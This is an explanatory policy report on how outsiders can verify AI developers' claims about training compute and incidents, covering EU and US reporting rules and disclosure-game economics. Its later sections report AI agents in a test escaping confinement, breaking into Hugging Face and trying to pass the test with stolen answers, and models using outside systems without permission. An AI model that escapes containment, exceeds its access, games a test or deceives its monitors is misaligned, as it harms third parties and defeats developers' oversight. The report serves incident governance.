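# Verifiable disclosure of training compute and incidents by AI developers

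## What does it mean for a disclosure to be verifiable?

A disclosure is verifiable if the recipient can check it without relying on the discloser's word alone. AI developers are the companies that train the models behind chatbots and other AI products. Outsiders would like to check how much computation a developer used to train a model and what went wrong while the company built, tested and ran it. The developer holds these records, and governments, customers and everyone else mostly have only its account of them.

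Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, a deliberately lower standard than mathematical proof. They draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions around it rather than its advertising. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and give a training compute figure as an example.

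### Training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a processor's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", would take about 53,000 of these processors running for a week.

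Regulators care about training compute because they want an indication of what a model can do before anyone has used it. Empirical patterns known as scaling laws link more training compute to lower prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Because compute rises with spending, a threshold on it spares small firms. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which limits the benefit of evading the rule. Heim and Koessler add that outside parties, such as the cloud companies that rent out processors, could check usage without learning the developer's methods.

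*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should seldom let it decide which safety measures a developer must take. That seems about right, but the filter works only if the compute figure is true, and the developer usually supplies that figure.

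### Incidents and near-misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure to control or secure it, caused harm or crossed a set boundary. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near-misses count, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm. Statutes also differ from one another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats near-misses as one type of incident and places them in a sequence from hazard to harm event. For example, a flaw that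 sometimes makes a coding assistant delete the wrong files is a hazard. It becomes a situation when a company connects the assistant to its live systems. If the assistant then issues a bad deletion command, the event is a near-miss if an engineer cancels the command in time and a harm event if nobody does.

Older industries deliberately record near-misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to investigate them under a no-blame principle. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that the US transport safety board's definition of a reportable incident includes some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues find no comparable, widely adopted system for AI.

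Some of the most important events happen before a model is released. If a model under test gets onto a network that its testers had closed to it, that is an incident, even though no customer has used the model. Developers also use models internally before release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model used this way might insert exploitable weaknesses into code or poison the data that trains its successors. Public incident databases rely heavily on press reports and submissions from outsiders, so they are poorly suited to catching such events. The only records of events during training and testing may be the developer's own.

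### Bare assertions and hard evidence

A developer can write "we used less than 10^25 FLOP" or "we had no serious incidents" whether or not it is true. Economists call such a bare assertion cheap talk. Hard evidence, by contrast, is material that a developer could produce only if its claim were true.

Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, illustrate the difference with a manager who wants to divide a sum of money among workers according to their output. If the manager only asks the workers how much they made, each can name any figure. If they have to bring what they made, they can't show more than they produced, but they can still show less by leaving some at home.

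In a slightly simplified version of their formalism, θ is the true state of affairs and E(θ) is the set of items a developer can produce in that state. An item that belongs to E(θ) for every possible θ is a bare assertion, because the recipient learns nothing just from receiving it. An item e is hard evidence for a claim if the claim is true in every state θ where E(θ) contains e.

In practice, how hard a piece of evidence is depends on how difficult it is to forge. A training log is a file of times, settings and error rates, and an engineer could type up a fake one. The log becomes hard evidence when something ties it to the real computation so closely that faking it is impossible, or at least far too expensive to be worthwhile. The argument that follows assumes, in developers' favor, that the log is genuine.

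### Soundness and completeness

A genuine document can still mislead if its owner leaves information out. A report is sound if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything it was meant to cover.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, model an informed party that holds verifiable evidence and may reveal all of it (the whole truth) or only some of it (a partial truth). A party with more evidence can pass for one with less, but not the reverse. They note that a false statement by a company listed on a stock exchange is a crime, while withholding information is sometimes legal and sometimes practically impossible to detect.

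Suppose a developer gives a regulator the genuine log of a training run that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the European threshold. The developer could have provided the same log if it had also made a much larger run in another data centre, or if it had kept training the same model after the last entry. In the notation above, the log belongs to E(θ) in all of these states, so it is hard evidence that the developer used at least 8 × 10^24 FLOP but no evidence that it stopped there. A lower bound is enough for a developer that wants to impress investors with the scale of its work, but a regulator enforcing a threshold needs an upper bound, which the log cannot provide.

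The same is true of incidents. A developer might publish a careful account of one failure, with dates, internal messages and confirmation from the people it hurt. The account can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the failure happened, but not whether there were others. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that regular sharing can, over time, provide evidence that an organisation finds and acknowledges its incidents, but that developers would need additional mechanisms to demonstrate that the sharing is complete. Even the evidence from regular sharing deserves some caution, because a company that publishes many minor incidents and hides one grave one will build up the same good record as a company that publishes everything, at least until somebody finds out.

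Even an honest developer faces two further difficulties in claiming that its list of incidents is complete. First, developers do not notice every incident, so they can honestly claim only to have listed the ones they know of. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Second, a claim of completeness depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues find no agreed rule for whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs, or when one model harms many people through many separate products.

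Training compute is easier to verify than incidents because it consumes a physical resource. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an auditor might uncover unreported activity by noticing that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using on a project. The number of processors and the hours they ran limit the total compute that the reported runs could have used, but there is no similar inventory to check incident reports against.

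A classic result in the economic theory of disclosure is that informed parties end up revealing everything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts that this result assumes the parties can prove any true claim. It fails when recipients do not know how much evidence a party holds and the party cannot prove that it has no more. An AI developer may be unable to prove claims of completeness, such as "this was our only large run" or "there were no other incidents", even when they are true.

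### Who wants to know, and what

Brundage and colleagues (2020) imagined questions from users, regulators, academics and rival developers. The 2026 auditing paper adds investors and insurers. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) expect better information about developers to affect what users choose, where investors put money and whether people can seek legal redress. Six audiences account for most of the questions, which are roughly as follows.

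| Audience | About training compute | About incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Has any model passed a legal threshold? | What led to the event, and does it call for action? |
| Competitors | How large are the rival's runs, and is a new one under way? | Does the rival follow good practice or cut corners? |
| Investors, with insurers | What is the money buying? | How often do failures happen, and how costly could they be? |
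| Customers | Does the model carry extra legal duties? | Do the promised safeguards work? |
| Affected third parties | Usually little | Did this system cause the loss, and who can prove it? |
| Public | How fast is the developer scaling up? | Are failures rare or routine? |

These audiences do not all need the same property. Someone injured by an AI system needs a sound account of that one event, not the rest of the list. An insurer setting a premium needs a failure rate, and a rate calculated from an incomplete list is wrong by an unknown amount. The regulator also needs a complete list to answer its threshold question, for the reason illustrated by the training log.

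Competing developers could learn from each other's failures, and each would like some assurance that the others are not skimping on safety. But Avin and colleagues describe a collective action problem, in which any developer that shares its incidents bears the reputational damage alone and cannot count on its rivals to share theirs.

### Why developers hold facts back

The main reasons given in the literature for withholding information include trade secrets and security, and they come mostly from researchers rather than the companies themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a developer divides its computing power could expose its research strategy and alert competitors to a new training run well before release. Security is a concern because a detailed description of a safeguard helps anyone who wants to get around it. According to the 2026 auditing paper, developers already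 withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The third reason is legal liability, for which the evidence is more indirect. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, argue that a voluntary system will not work if companies fear that the agency receiving their reports will fine them. They found that few systems are designed both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, because the two aims require conflicting designs.

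Trade secrets and security give a developer grounds to keep a fact from rivals or attackers, but much weaker grounds to keep it from a regulator that can hold it in confidence. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose summaries for the public and fuller detail for regulators and trusted third parties, while Avin and colleagues propose that auditors see the restricted material and then vouch for the claims. Liability is harder to address, because the regulator may be the audience the developer fears. Charnock and colleagues concede that summarising does not remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads. A developer with something to hide can also cite any of these three reasons, and to outsiders its refusal looks the same as that of a company protecting a real secret.

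## What must developers report now, and who sees it?

As of December 2026, developers' main legal duties to report come from the European Union's AI Act and laws in three US states. There is no general US federal duty. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour while testing a model may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless the event also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific reporting rule.

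| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or the developer knows it will | Two weeks | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Article 78 protects the details; the Commission publishes a list of models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
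| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Release of a general-purpose model in the EU | On request | Technical documentation, including training compute | AI Office and national authorities | Article 78 | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The incident and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Article 78 | As above |
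| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
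| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The office issues yearly reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to report the same kind of incident as the California and New York laws. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically and require very little information in a report.

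### The European Union

The AI Act is the only one of these laws under which a regulator can expect to see a compute figure. Once the training compute of a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) reaches 10^25 FLOP, its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and provide evidence that the model met the threshold. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk, so outsiders can learn that a model is over the threshold but not by how much.

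Developers record the compute figure in the model's technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act lists the computing resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations, along with training time and energy consumption. Developers keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on the model receive separate documents, for which Annex XII requires no compute figure. The public receives a summary of the training data, which doesn't include the figure either.

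The duty to report incidents covers only developers of systemic-risk models. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code and then use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

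These reports cover much more than American ones. Under the Code, they include the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the developer's response and a root cause analysis. They include near-misses only as background, when these form a pattern that may be connected to a serious incident. A near-miss that never led to a serious incident doesn't require a report.

A larger gap is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Code commits signatories to managing risks over a model's whole life, so a signatory might report a pre-release event anyway, but the Act probably could not compel it to. This matters because the developer may have the only record of such events, as the previous section explained.

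The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An answer that leaves out a large training run is incomplete, so the developer could be fined even if every log it handed over was genuine.

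Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the information they receive. Arnold and Llerena note that its fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. They suggest that the US government could learn about American companies this way. This route would be unusual but might be quick.

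### The American states

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts toward the total. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

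- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets this bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, under conditions that the next part of this section examines.

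Besides incident reports, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office can pass what it receives to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. It must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. This gives the state at least one source of information that the developer doesn't control, although an outsider is unlikely to know about a failure inside a company's test environment.

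SB 53 does not require a developer to attach evidence to an incident report, so the state receives what the previous section called an assertion. That assertion is backed by a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made in good faith and carries a maximum fine of $1 million. A developer counts as "large" at $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue for the year, and much less for the leading developers.

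New York and Illinois differ from California in other respects, but all three laws use the same definition, so an event that falls outside one will usually fall outside the others. Arnold and Llerena also complain that some state laws restrict what officials can do with companies' assessments of their internal models. They think these findings are much less useful if they stay in an Illinois state agency, because the federal government is the main actor on national security.

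Several older federal and state rules can also apply to AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella note that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that conceals known dangers may also face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers. These rules all depend on an effect on investors, data or consumers, so they may not cover a model that misbehaves during testing.

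### Does any US rule require the compute figure?

None of the American duties described above requires a developer to report its total training compute. California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide who is covered, but the reports they require have no entry for the total. A developer that puts its own total at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, does not have to show either state how it arrived at that number, and neither state has a routine filing to check it against.

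The federal government came closer in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024), a Greek news report from that January, describes how developers of powerful models had to share information about them with the Department of Commerce and report the computing systems capable of training them. The order set the threshold for most models at 10^26 FLOP. Above it, companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of each one, but the order did not explicitly require developers to report the total compute used to train a model.

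Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made this reporting quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the regulation. Data on cluster capacity would have helped check other claims, because capacity limits how much training a company can do in a given period. No American regulator now routinely collects this data for that purpose.

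The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would restore part of the duty. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models, and information about their training, before release. Whether that information would include a FLOP total would probably depend on the regulations.

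### The Hugging Face breach under state law

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their test environment during an internal test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably would not have required it to.

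Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply, because they require harm that nobody suffered here. The third kind is loss of control. Most people would say this happened when the agents reached the internet after OpenAI had deliberately denied them access, but the definition also requires a death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception. For the breach to qualify on this ground, three things have to be true together.

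**The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but Arnold and Llerena offer another reading, that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. If deception depends on an agent's intent, it may be very hard to establish.

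**It did so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".** The breach happened during an evaluation meant to measure how well the agents could exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so they think this element is arguably met. OpenAI could reply that the test, in its own description, prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation, and that breaking out of a test environment is a form of such exploitation.

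**It did so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused no injuries and limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat. But California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers a model that evades its developer's control, and the element concerns what the event shows about future danger rather than the damage already done, so a regulator could argue that the breach qualifies. I think the element could be met, but a company's lawyers could defend a decision not to report.

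All three elements have to hold, so doubts about each one compound. For illustration, if a lawyer gave each element a 70% chance and treated them as independent, the chance of a reportable incident would be only about 34%. The developer also makes this judgement privately, before anyone else knows about the event. A state agency that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened or the company's lawyers decided that one element was missing.

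Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the test is circular. Officials often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or whether an event signals greater risk, yet the law makes the duty to report depend on the answer. They would instead require a report when the government could learn something new about the risks from an event, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too. Since the reports are short, they argue, a broader duty would place little burden on companies.

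They also want the reports to include more, since even a full filing under existing state law would leave out how secure OpenAI's test environment was, how long the company took to notice the breach and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. They propose giving agencies the power to investigate and to set the detailed rules. To reduce the burden, a company could send a minimal notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards. Periodic reports would cover models that the public can't use.

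### Washington, October to December 2026

Federal officials began to act after Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in October that models it was testing had used outside systems without permission, including a State Department website. The White House had just set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.

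On 9 October the force issued a statement that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Eight days later Clayton was still discussing what the rules should be. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes mandatory reporting as something the force was considering, with recommendations due to the president within 120 days of its creation. The October statement is therefore better understood as a demand backed by political pressure than as a new legal duty. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill may feel considerable pressure to comply, but that pressure gives outsiders no way to know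 whether they did.

On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with a more detailed document containing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. The National Law Review sets out their two central definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

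"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by planting hidden commands in text that the agent reads. It also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, though one event can be both. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the developer.

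The Hugging Face breach fits this definition fairly clearly. Without being told to, the agents left the environment OpenAI had confined them to, and the result was serious. The definition does not require deception, injury or a billion dollars in damage. The federal definition therefore covers a breach that the state definition may miss, but reporting under it is optional.

The practices also cover evidence more fully than the state laws do. Companies should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs good enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and preserve the model's weights, its intermediate versions and the actions that safeguards rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. An investigator with access to this material could later check the company's account against it. After meeting any legal duties, companies should voluntarily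 report incidents and near-misses to the NSA and to a NIST centre called CAISSI, including what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised.

Although the guidance is voluntary, the National Law Review expects courts to use its practices as a benchmark when deciding whether a company acted reasonably, and expects its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The Review also notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers, and advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Companies that follow this advice may write thorough accounts that outsiders have trouble obtaining.

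CAISI's own condition raises further doubts. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office, a claim that is less certain than the rest. A centre of this size could collect reports but would find it harder to check them.

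In November, NIST published a road map for updating its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. MeriTalk notes that the road map contains no deadlines. On 12 November the force discussed progress on national standards for incident reports by developers. UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that members also considered how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. At the end of the month, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

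Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, said in October that the government would not simply wait for companies to declare their work done. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes his suggestion that outside auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance. Six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls at the White House in September have since set dates for the auditing part. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor who reports to the board may improve what the company knows about itself, but the public benefits only if someone outside the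 company also sees the findings.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its rivals

Anthropic has proposed a federal law and shared a draft with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report certain kinds of grave, imminent risk. This could make reporting more complete, because the duty to report would not fall only on developers, who may have reason to hide problems.

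Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. As he describes it, this requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach even without proof of deception or casualties.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's defence in his newsletter, thezvi, but is unpersuaded. He objects that the draft keeps California's thresholds of $1 billion or 50 casualties, and says that an event like the Hugging Face breach would trigger nothing under them. He seems right about the government's power to block a model, since Baker Botts' summary applies the thresholds to that power. His objection is less convincing for reporting, if the containment clause works as Cimino describes. His concern about evaluators is stronger, because the developer would choose its own, and that evaluator might be the government's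 only source of information inside the company. Cimino acknowledges the problem of "evaluator shopping" and says Anthropic is still working on it and on stricter requirements for incident reports.

The other main objection is that the federal draft would pre-empt, or override, some state rules on incident reporting. Cimino says Congress should do this only in exchange for a strong national standard, and Mowshowitz denies that the draft is one. For incident reports alone, the exchange might be a good one today because state laws require so little. It would look worse if states were about to require more, and California may be. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers.

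The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the competing bills, defines incidents too narrowly to cover the event that prompted it. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

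The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would have barred states from adding new incident reporting duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is now revising it to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

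## When does a developer's silence give it away?

The laws described above often let developers stay silent. No American rule requires them to disclose a training compute total, and a company's lawyers can often defend a decision not to report an incident. But outsiders can sometimes infer what a developer is withholding by considering why it stayed silent. Economists developed a theory of this around 1980, mostly to describe sellers and buyers of ordinary products. It predicts that, under certain conditions, buyers can work out whatever a silent seller is withholding.

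### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, asked whether a seller who knows a product's quality can hide it by saying nothing. In both models the seller can be as vague as it likes but can't lie, for instance because buyers can check every statement.

Suppose that the quality of an AI developer's safety record lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the value and can prove it. Customers don't know it, and they pay a price equal to their best estimate. The argument then runs like this:

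1. If every developer stays silent, customers estimate the average, 0.5.
2. Any developer above 0.5 would earn more by proving its quality, so it does.
3. Customers realise that the silent developers are all below 0.5, and lower their estimate to 0.25.
4. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing, which brings the estimate for the rest down to 0.125.
5. The estimate keeps halving until only a developer at 0 has no reason to speak.

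Economists call this process unravelling. Describing it in rounds only makes the reasoning easier to follow. Grossman emphasises that buyers need no experience with the seller, because they can work out the end point before anyone discloses anything.

He illustrates this with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A vague statement doesn't protect the seller either. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

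His general proof works by contradiction. Suppose a good seller and a bad seller make the same vague statement and receive the same price. If that price is fair on average, buyers are overpaying the bad seller and underpaying the good one. But the good seller could have proved its exact quality and charged more, so it was not maximising its profit. Two sellers of different quality therefore can't end up making the same statement.

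Milgrom reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to show. If the buyer resolves to ignore everything the salesman says, the salesman has no reason to say anything useful, and neither can gain by changing course alone. Milgrom finds this outcome unreasonable because a buyer who received precise and relevant evidence would use it. Once he requires the buyer to respond sensibly to any report that might arrive, full disclosure is the only outcome left. The buyer treats whatever the salesman withholds as unfavourable, so the salesman does best by telling everything.

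In Grossman's model, a law that forbids lying makes a law that requires disclosure unnecessary. If AI developers met his conditions, California could keep its ban on false statements and drop its reporting requirements, because companies would volunteer the same facts.

### What the argument takes for granted

That conclusion depends on several conditions:

- The developer holds hard evidence of the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be.
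- Showing the evidence costs nothing, either in money or in secrets.
- The audience knows that the developer has the evidence.
- The audience works out what silence implies and acts on it.
- Everyone agrees which facts are bad news, and the developer cares only about looking good on that scale.

Milgrom points out that the evidence condition is demanding, because his buyer can check each piece of data and also a statement like "I have reported everything I know". AI developers find this kind of claim, that a disclosure is complete, the hardest to prove. The next section covers evidence games, models in which a party can prove some facts but can't prove that it has shown them all.

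The audience must also be able to take in everything it is shown. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly assumes that the others are no better than the weakest one shown. The buyer still learns less than in the original model. An understaffed agency that reads only a handful of safety results from each developer would be in the same position, even if every result was genuine.

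Grossman considers what a seller can do when proof is too expensive. A carmaker may struggle to prove that it builds its cars well, but anyone can see when a car breaks down, so it can offer a warranty. A full warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the car breaks down, and a seller that offers less makes buyers suspect that its product is poor.

An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers if an incident it had concealed came to light. This might work for ordinary failures but less well for the most worrying ones, because some concealed incidents will never come to light and a catastrophe could cost more than the company can pay. Grossman's simplest version also assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas businesses that use AI models can affect the chance of an incident through what they connect the models to.

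### When the evidence may not exist

Dye (1985) changed one condition by assuming that a company may have no evidence and, if so, cannot prove that it has none. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in 1988. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the general solution, which becomes fairly simple when every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Let p be the probability that the developer holds evidence of its quality, and let c be the quality below which a developer with evidence hides it. A silent developer then belongs to one of two groups. Developers without evidence make up a share 1 − p of the total and have an average quality of 1/2. Developers hiding bad evidence make up a share pc and have an average quality of c/2. A customer who sees only silence estimates the average over both groups:

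((1 − p) × 1/2 + pc × c/2) / ((1 − p) + pc)

A developer whose quality is exactly c must be indifferent between hiding and disclosing, so this estimate has to equal c. Setting them equal gives pc² + 2(1 − p)c − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

c = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The total share of developers that stay silent, with or without evidence, is √(1 − p). The table shows this share for a few values of p.

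| Chance that a developer holds evidence (p) | Developers with evidence hide quality below (c) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only one developer in a hundred lacks evidence, another nine can withhold theirs and pass as developers that have none. This helps them only a little, because customers estimate a silent developer's quality at just 0.09. The honest developer without evidence suffers most, since its quality is 0.5 on average but customers treat it as one of the worst.

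This model probably explains little of the silence about training compute. A company that spends heavily on processors knows roughly how much computation it bought, and everyone knows that it knows. Smith raises the same doubt about applying the model to company earnings, asking how a firm could lack any worthwhile information about them. When p is practically 1, as in these cases, he considers the cost of disclosure a likelier explanation for silence.

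Incidents are different, because developers miss some of them. A company that says nothing about incidents may have had none, failed to notice any, or noticed one and kept quiet. Under the model, this silence would be more informative if it were common knowledge that developers keep good records. If a regulator required every developer to log what its AI agents do, p would rise and fewer companies could plausibly claim not to know. This would have some effect even if the regulator rarely read the logs.

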